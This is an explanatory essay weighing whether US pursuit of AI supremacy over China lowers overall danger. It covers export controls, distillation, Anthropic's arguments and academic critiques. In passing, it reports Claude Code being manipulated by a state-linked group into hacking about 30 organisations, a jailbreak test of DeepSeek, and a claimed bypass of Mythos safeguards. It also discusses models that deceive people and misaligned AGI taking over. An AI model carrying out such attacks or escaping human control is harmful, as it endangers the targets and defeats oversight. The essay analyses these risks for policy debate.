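# Does the pursuit of national AI supremacy reduce danger overall, or only buy a short-lived advantage?

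## What supremacy policy is, and which dangers it is meant to reduce

Artificial intelligence (AI) supremacy is a state's clear superiority in the most capable AI systems and in the means to build and use them. Supremacy policy is government action aimed mainly at gaining or keeping that superiority, by speeding up AI development at home or holding a rival back. The United States and China both practise it. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and President Donald Trump has made "dominance" in AI a declared goal of federal policy since January 2025. Supporters argue that an American lead makes the world safer, while critics argue that such a lead is brief and leaves the shared dangers in place or adds to them.

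### What winning would consist of

American officials have mostly left AI supremacy undefined. In Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump committed the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order's definitions section defines only "artificial intelligence". In December 2025 he signed another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he promised "dominance across many domains" but again did not define it. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's main strategy, he calls for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged".

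The plan compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear goal, reaching the Moon. In reactions to the plan that Brookie, Herr and colleagues published in July 2025, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked what the United States was racing toward. Without an answer, Herr wrote, it will be hard to know when the race is won or whether winning was worth it. Two other contributors, Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal, observed that the American, European and British plans all aim to win but have "no common scoreboard".

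A few people have proposed definitions of AI supremacy or similar goals. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as the whole world consolidating around the American "tech stack", the chips, cloud services, models and applications that make up a working AI product. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, complained that policymakers had no adequate concept of AI supremacy and defined it as the greatest relative ability to manage the whole chain from basic research through commercial products and military uses to geopolitics. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, define dominance as developing and deploying the most capable models at a pace and scale that adversaries cannot match.

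The choice of measure changes which policies look good. Every advanced chip that the American designer Nvidia sells in China brings victory, as Sacks defines it, a little closer. It also helps a rival train better models, which is a loss by Frazier and Rozenshtein's definition. The most usable single measure is probably the lead, which is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. It leaves out market share and everyday use, where a country may be ahead or behind for different reasons.

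### How a follower catches up

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Developers train one by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. Training takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips that fill whole data centres. Running the finished model also takes compute. The model itself is stored as a file, so anyone who obtains the file has the model without paying to train it.

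A follower can advance in several ways. It can train its own model on chips it buys or makes, or on chips it rents in another country. It can steal a rival's weights, or use the open-weight models that some developers publish, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It can also distil a stronger model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require a break-in or a copy of the weights, only access to the stronger model through one or more customer accounts.

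### The American tools

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries or buyers. The first round, in 2022, covered the chips that train and run AI models and the equipment for manufacturing them, and Washington later added more categories, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The United States also needed its allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict equipment sales, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. China still had access to some advanced chips under licence, computing in third countries, older chip technology and open-source research, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service report for Congress.

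The policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to compute, called the AI Diffusion Framework ("diffusion" means the spread of AI capability to other countries). Trump dropped it after allies objected. In December 2025 he went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that the licences came with volume caps, testing in the United States and a 25% tariff.

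In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export controls again, this time to restrict the renting of chips in overseas data centres. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and sellers face extra licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bills in the Senate would go further, for instance by requiring the government to track chips after sale.

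The other half of the policy is to speed up AI development at home. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to find and undo measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety wherever they stood in the way of dominance. The White House (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in the Action Plan that followed in July. Some aim to remove rules; for example, agencies are to consider a state's AI regulation when they award AI-related funds. Others speed up permits for data centres, provide federal land for them and their power stations, and support domestic chip factories.

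Alongside measures to speed up AI development, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in extracts annotated by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and proposes research on interpreting and controlling them. It also encourages American open-weight models, partly to keep the world from standardising on Chinese ones. This is hard to reconcile with guarding a lead, since a published model gives every follower the same starting point.

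Protecting AI from theft and copying is a newer concern. The Action Plan calls for defence and security agencies to help AI companies guard against hackers and insiders. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web reported that the AI company Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promises to share intelligence with companies and to "explore" penalties, while a House bill would require an official assessment within 180 days, create a public list of offenders, and authorise sanctions but not require them. The article favours a hard line but acknowledges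 that the public record does not show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the charge as a pretext for a new round of technology controls.

The most drastic measure so far restricted who could use a model at all. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to an official cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), another company had claimed to have found a way around Mythos's safeguards, and the administration wanted the model locked down while it hardened its national security systems. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export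 controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the department exempted selected partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

The order startled lawyers. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For years it had also advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Ten days earlier, on June 2, Trump had taken a much gentler approach to the same problem with an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary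 and gives officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### China's counterpart

China published its ambitions earlier, in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which set objectives for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Carchidi and Soliman stress that each stage ties basic research to practical uses in fields such as manufacturing, medicine and defence. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" initiative continues this approach by promoting everyday use of AI across industry, science and public services. China also wants to be self-sufficient in chips. It had this goal long before 2022, but CSIS judges that the American controls clearly sped up the effort. Both governments want strong models and wide use of them, but China's published goals put more weight on use.

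### Five dangers, and who bears them

The overall threat from AI means every serious harm it could cause, from any source and to anyone. These harms are of five kinds, which affect different people.

The danger Washington talks about most is attack or coercion by a rival state. The argument is that if China gained a decisive advantage, American economic and military power would collapse, and some fear for liberal democracy as well. Axios found this to be one of the few beliefs that Trump and Biden shared. The danger is to the leading country and the allies it protects. Whatever makes the United States more secure against Chinese AI is likely to make China less secure against American AI, so a lead may move the danger from one country to the other without reducing the total. The total falls only if the leading government would use its advantage with more restraint than the other would. That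 may well be true, but it is a judgement about governments rather than technology.

Criminals and terrorists, by contrast, threaten everyone. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite fears that AI will let people synthesise viruses or devise new neurotoxins. Pathogens and cyberattacks spread across borders, so the danger depends on the weakest safeguard on any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it. The June 2026 alarm concerned an American model, and a leading country's own products can be the source of the danger for as long as it leads.

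The same is even more true of loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend, in ways people cannot correct. If this happens with the most capable systems, it will probably happen first in the leading country, but the harm could reach everyone. The Action Plan comes close to this subject when it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, but it presents this chiefly as an obstacle to using AI in defence.

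War can also start without any government planning to win one. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind might strike early, or misread a rival's preparations. Herr draws a comparison with the contest between Britain and Germany to build ever larger battleships before the First World War, in which industry helped to drive the competition away from what national security required. Such a war would endanger both rivals, their allies and bystanders. Of the five dangers, this is the only one that the pursuit of supremacy could plausibly create by itself. It could do so through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind.

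Repression by a government falls on its own people. American policy addresses this danger only marginally. The Action Plan has a federal testing centre check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and Sacks, in the White House announcement of the plan, spoke of avoiding "Orwellian uses" of AI. An American lead might slow the sale of Chinese surveillance tools abroad, but it would not obviously help a dissident in China, and it would not protect Americans from repression by their own government.

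National threat is the part of the overall threat that falls on one country. A policy can lower the national threat while leaving the overall threat unchanged or raising it. Official documents promise national security, but much more than that is needed to support the argument that supremacy makes *the world* safer.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Supremacy policy can be judged on whether it produces a lead and whether that lead reduces danger. Producing a lead depends on chips, money and talent. CSIS is already doubtful about export controls, finding that they have made limited progress towards their goal of constraining Chinese AI, and in April 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) described China as narrowing the gap. Whether a lead reduces danger depends on what the leader does with the extra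 months and how others react to being behind. Even if export controls fully succeeded in producing a lead, they could fail to reduce danger if the leader used the time only to go faster.

A measure can also affect danger in ways that don't depend on who is ahead. If the June 2026 order made hacking with Mythos harder, it would have done so whether China was six months behind, level or ahead. Guarding model weights against theft keeps them from criminals as well as from the Chinese government. A government could get these benefits without seeking supremacy.

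## The case that a lead makes the world safer

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI disagree about why. The Trump administration and its allies treat winning as the goal. Others, most of whom also worry about losing control of AI, want a lead because a country that is well ahead has time to test and repair its systems without letting a rival overtake it. The two groups often support the same laws but would use a lead very differently.

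### Winning as the goal

Trump's January 2025 order gives three purposes for AI dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Mahmood (2026) addresses the last in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He writes that AI can already find thousands of flaws in software that people thought secure, and that it will probably speed up weapons research, though nobody can predict when. He also warns that America might lose its lead, that dangerous abilities spread quickly to hostile states and criminals, and that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its models.

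Mahmood concludes that the government should remove rules that delay data centres, tighten export controls and develop ways to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects. He rejects what he calls "safetyism" and "doomerism", but he still wants federal agencies to test frontier models independently and adversaries to prove by technical means that they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

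American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* shares this goal but proposes different methods. The firm, which draws on former senior national security officials, thinks the winner will be the country that innovates and spreads its technology fastest. It quotes the Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, and adds that any such country will have a significant presence in the Chinese market. It therefore considers trying to slow China down "likely to prove particularly counterproductive" and suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI may already have outlived their usefulness. It instead favors light regulation and a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state AI laws.

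As an argument about American security, this is fairly straightforward. If AI will decide wars and economic growth, any country would rather have better AI than its adversary. Both Mahmood and American Global Strategies more or less assume that the rest of the world would be safer too. Neither says how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, so any delay for the sake of safety seems to give up part of the lead.

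### A lead as time to spend

The best-known early argument that a lead makes the world safer is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He begins with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems could do scientific research day and night, which might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.

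Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do in war. The coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If AI squeezes decades of progress into a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire.

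His next premise is that China can compete. In 2024 it could already make chips good enough for AI, though perhaps not enough of them. In the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the rest, because security at American laboratories was poor.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would give a country time to work on safety. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, in what he calls an intelligence explosion, before anyone knows how to control the resulting systems reliably. Developers might need to pause for six months during this period. They might also need to shift much of their compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend. A country two years ahead could "cash in" six months of its lead and still be eighteen months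 ahead. A country two months ahead would end up four months behind by doing the same, so it almost certainly wouldn't pause.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to work in place of a lead. If an advantage of a few months could be decisive, either side would be tempted to cheat, and each would fear that the other was already cheating. He proposes getting far ahead first and negotiating afterwards.

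Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar but more modest argument. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and he admitted that the whole approach "may be futile".

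Amodei also explained to Schneider why someone worried about AI races would support export controls. A country can stay ahead by going faster, but that leaves less time to be careful. Holding its rival back widens the gap without making its own developers hurry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described this lead as a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He doesn't think the buffer could last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

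Amodei has sometimes hoped for more than a buffer. In a January 2025 essay, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he suggested that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, since AI systems can help build better AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with using the lead to proceed more cautiously. If an advantage compounds, six months of caution sets the leader back by more than six months' worth of progress, so the leader has a stronger reason to keep going.

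### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out the fullest recent version of the case. It predicts that "transformative" AI will have arrived by 2028, and describes this as something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, a phrase Amodei often uses. It says American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones at the time of publication, although the company called such estimates uncertain. It also says China's AI companies have world-class talent but have kept up only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.

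If the United States and its allies stop all this, Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In one of the two possible worlds it describes, Washington has acted, the American lead has reached that length and is still growing, and China cannot match a major American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI there runs most of the world economy, deters attacks and gives the United States more to bargain with.

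In the other scenario, Washington has not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has, and it sells cheap, slightly weaker systems to much of the world. China does not need the best model to gain the upper hand. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but it also counts adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval it expects.

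The company makes three requests of American policymakers:

- close the loopholes in export controls, including smuggling, foreign data centres, and the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines;
- deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that it is illegal and by helping companies to share intelligence about it;
- promote exports of American AI.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict remote access to chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published the paper.

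The estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead is the weakest part of the paper. It assumes that the United States has a large advantage in compute and that China keeps up mostly through shortcuts. Both assumptions may be right, but Anthropic shows no calculation that converts extra chips into months of lead. The upper end is also the longest lead that Amodei had considered feasible fifteen months earlier. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, calls the paper's choice between two worlds a false dichotomy, since China could keep pace in AI without spreading authoritarian rule around the world.

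All three requests would help to create or extend a lead, but none would oblige an American company to use any of that lead for caution, which is the reason for the requests. Amodei partly addressed this a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would have the power to block a model that failed.

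### Four ways a lead could reduce danger

One argument for a lead is that it would keep dangerous abilities from authoritarian states. Amodei argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could replace them in surveillance, persuasion and eventually combat. A government with such tools could become almost impossible to overthrow and could also threaten other countries. He compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

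Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

This assumes that a Chinese company would hand its model, or the flaws it found, to the state before anyone could repair them. Ding grants that the assumption has some merit, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply to AI laboratories. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting.

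The example also depends on new abilities quickly becoming usable power. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new military ability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He allows that AI may be different if it speeds up its own development. Anthropic's view is probably strongest for software attacks, because an attacker needs no new factories or regiments to use a model that finds flaws.

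An attacker may not need its own country's model. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 about a hacking campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The group had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Chhabra presented this as a reason to stay ahead, but it is at least as good a reason to control who uses American models, since the American lead did not prevent the attack and an American model made it possible.

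A lead does even less for people inside China, since their government can have much stronger AI than its citizens do while remaining well behind the United States. Amodei himself warns that even if several powers were evenly matched, each could still repress its own people. At best, keeping China behind might delay the worst forms of surveillance by a year or two.

A lead could relieve the pressure to skip tests. Anthropic expects American and Chinese companies to release models sooner and test them less if they are nearly level, and governments to hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind. Some evidence supports the point about governments. Amodei told Schneider that opponents of American safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". But the United States was ahead at the time, so a modest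 lead evidently had not stopped opponents from making the argument.

The company also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to want the more careful companies to stay ahead, but they don't show that a bigger lead would make those companies more careful.

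A lead over China lets American companies slow down only if competition with China is why they hurry. They also compete with each other, and a company two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory might be only two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable can bind both countries. This is reasonable, but the benefit then depends on Congress passing such a law. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even his milder proposals.

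How long a lead has to be depends on how much safety measures slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If so, the United States can adopt them now without waiting for a longer lead. A long lead is essential only if safety requires something like Aschenbrenner's six-month pause.

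**A lead can give defenders a head start.** When a model learns to find software flaws, its developer can let the owners of important software use it before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The head start lasts until the first dangerous follower catches up, which might be a criminal with an open-weight model. Mahmood estimates that open-weight models match the frontier after three months on average. A 12-month lead over China's best laboratory would help little if someone else published an equally capable model after three months. Theft could end the head start at once, which is why Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to improve their security before almost anything else.

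Defenders must also be able to use the time a lead gives them. A software company can write a patch and send it to its users. Biology is harder, because stopping an outbreak means detecting it, then vaccinating and treating large numbers of people. Amodei and Mahmood both expect attackers to have the advantage in biology. A few months' warning might still let a government stockpile protective equipment or strengthen safeguards on models, but it would have no equivalent of a software patch.

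**Setting rules and bargaining from strength.** Aschenbrenner takes nuclear non-proliferation as his precedent. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. He would have the United States offer China a similar deal once it was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return would accept limits on dangerous uses and common safety standards.

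Amodei prefers to start with allies. In 2024 he proposed that democracies use military superiority as a "stick" and the benefits of AI as a "carrot", according to the extract in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. His June 2026 version is a coalition whose members share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying chips to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. He told Schneider that the plan was not to "crush our adversaries", which he didn't think would work.

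A deal of this kind requires the weaker side to prefer an agreement to catching up or fighting. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" at the start, and he would offer a deal partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. China would have to believe that it had already lost, but a government twelve months behind, with good engineers and plenty of electricity, might well believe that it could still win. The United States would also have to make the offer, and someone who wants dominance for its own sake has less reason to do so the further ahead the country gets.

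The same months cannot serve all these purposes. If the United States uses half of a 12-month lead for safety, it has six months left to deter China or press it into a deal. Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead. Defenders could work while developers test, so those two uses of time combine fairly well, but caution and military superiority do not.

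### Who would hold the lead, and who argues for it

A democratic government could also abuse AI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both imagine a lead large enough to overwhelm other countries' defences. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* links their language to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, and it is not obvious that any government should have that much power.

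Amodei takes this seriously, ranking democracies with strong AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. Armies and intelligence services in democracies normally face legal limits on acting against their own citizens, and their members can refuse unlawful orders. A leader might get around both protections with AI tools because they need so few people to run them. Amodei adds that some democracies are already letting these safeguards erode.

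His reply is to keep the lead and restrict what governments may do with it. He would allow democracies to use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. In June 2026 he proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, limits on the government buying personal data for mass surveillance, and a right to AI advice for people facing action by the state. Aschenbrenner instead says that he trusts democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and that he doesn't claim to know the right values.

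These replies show reasonably well that, if somebody must be ahead, a government with courts, elections and a free press is the better choice, even if it is far from perfect. They are less convincing as a defense of a very large lead. Amodei himself argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against powerful AI. That would also be true if the United States were the attacker, so the further ahead it gets, the more the rest of the world has to depend on its domestic safeguards. Several of the safeguards Amodei wants are still proposals.

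The other direct objection is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Export controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI abroad would help it find customers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Ding adds that many of the people best qualified to criticise the *2028* paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

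In his testimony, Chhabra answered this sort of suspicion by saying that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profits. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other restricted countries, wherever they operate, and he said he knew of no other frontier developer that had gone so far. Anthropic did give up customers, but Chhabra also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions across the industry, which would stop Anthropic's American competitors from taking that business. The testing law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 is probably better evidence of good faith, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

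## The case that the advantage is brief and the danger shared

Critics of supremacy policy argue that a lead in AI is too brief to be worth what a country gives up for it, and that the worst dangers would reach the leader anyway. The law professor Gilad Abiri makes the fullest version of this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He criticizes one part of supremacy policy, the removal of safety rules so that a country's AI companies can go faster. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the thinking behind it as "win first, tidy up later".

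Abiri says loosening safety rules to get ahead in AI makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot soon close, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than a country loses by releasing powerful AI with few safeguards. He thinks all three assumptions are false, though his evidence is much better against some than others.

### How quickly rivals catch up

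Abiri takes his main figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024.

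Abiri gives several reasons why a lead in AI is brief. Methods improve so fast that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and developers openly released about two-thirds of the large models of 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model with a training run that cost about $6 million. Abiri accepts that the total development cost was probably much higher, but he thinks the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

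Some of this is weaker evidence than he suggests. A gap in scores doesn't measure a lead in months, and it shrinks automatically on any test where both models approach full marks. Falling costs also help the leader, which can use the same methods on far more chips. Their more certain effect is to bring any given ability within reach of more people each year, including criminals, and that matters more for misuse than for the rivalry with China.

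His basic claim still looks right. Even Anthropic measures the current American lead in months. The two sides disagree less about the size of that lead than about whether better enforcement could extend it to a year or two.

### What safety rules cost

AI companies have told the US government that burdensome regulation would help China. Abiri replies that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate", and offers evidence from several industries:

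- Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". This cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and the firms that took part raised 15% more money.
- The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.
- A review of 58 studies found that strict but flexible environmental rules typically raise productivity.
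- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from more than halved the time it needed to clear data for use.

These examples show that a good regulator can be quick, but most of them compare one kind of regulation with another, whereas the companies are comparing regulation with none. A decision on a new drug still takes about ten months, which may be longer than the American lead in AI.

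One figure that Abiri introduces as early data on AI regulation is actually about digital assets. It shows that 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make the digital asset market grow.

The most relevant case is China, which since 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri cites a finding by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, that this requirement delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. The finding is good evidence that Chinese companies face delays too, not only American ones. It also complicates Abiri's argument, because six months is a long time if leads last only months. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standard paperwork to file.

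Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hit small ones hardest. He is probably right that testing and disclosure would cost AI developers little, and the Astral Codex Ten estimate supports this. But we can't tell from his cases what a long pause like Aschenbrenner's would cost.

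### Near, medium and long term

Abiri uses a timetable from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony to test whether speed brings security. The timetable covers roughly the next year, one to three years out, and everything after that.

In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and, above all, disinformation. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. He discusses three remedies: labelling pictures to show where they came from and who altered them, requiring platforms to disclose how their algorithms spread content, and making platforms legally liable for harm they could have foreseen. All three need laws or agreements between governments. A lead over China doesn't help with any of them, since a propagandist doesn't need the best model.

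The medium-term danger is biological weapons. Abiri cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that language models can give non-experts laboratory protocols and help when an experiment goes wrong. Governments could respond by screening DNA orders, testing models before release and watching the largest training runs, all of which require a regulator with real powers. Open-weight models are a particular problem because nobody can withdraw one after publication. American rules alone would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing such a model, and Abiri accepts that countries acting separately cannot contain the risk.

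His discussion of the long term is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at tasks such as planning and reasoning. This period began in July 2026 if counted from Amodei's testimony. Abiri answers three arguments for reaching AGI as fast as possible.

Abiri disputes the argument that democracies must develop AI first to build in their own values, because being first is no protection if others can take the system and alter it. His example, that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days, is a poor one. Meta published Llama 3 deliberately, and the news article he cites dates from March 2023 and concerns an earlier model. A government can forbid publication, and better security can make theft harder, so the spread of a model depends partly on policy.

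Others argue that researchers can learn to align advanced AI only by working with it. Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to frontier models and still struggle to stop the models from deceiving people. He thinks compulsory tests and staged releases would let researchers study each system in a more orderly way.

The remaining argument is that a leader's gains compound while its safety discoveries help everyone, so it loses more through caution than it gets back. Abiri answers with cases in which early rules did not stop progress. In 1975, for example, biologists who had paused some genetic research met at Asilomar in California and agreed on containment rules. Decades of productive work followed without a known public health incident. The comparison makes Abiri's case look a little stronger than it is, because those biologists were not competing with a hostile state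 for military superiority.

He is more persuasive when he says that nobody may be able to recall a misaligned AGI. If so, the checks have to come before deployment, whether a country is ahead or behind.

### Why the winner may lose too

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether even a state that cares only about itself should race. They begin by granting what supporters of a race believe: AGI is possible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who owns it, and a rival is already racing or soon will be.

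The paper then describes five catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AGI could take over. People could misuse AGI that obeys them perfectly. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could end in social collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much power to AI systems that they could not take it back. Solving alignment would directly address only takeover. Preventing the other four also requires laws, treaties and institutions that have had time to adapt.

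A race leaves less time for all this and for technical research. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value if competitive pressure keeps a company from stopping after a bad result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states. The numbers below are one state's payoffs at each step of their argument. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

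| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The AI race starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. By the end it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

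The argument depends almost entirely on the last row. In the row above it, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race. Only the extra benefits of cooperation in the last row change that, and the two authors leave open how likely such cooperation is. They may also have rated racing too favorably. In a footnote, they say that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a second racer adds enough to the risk of extinction, a state should hold back even when its rival doesn't.

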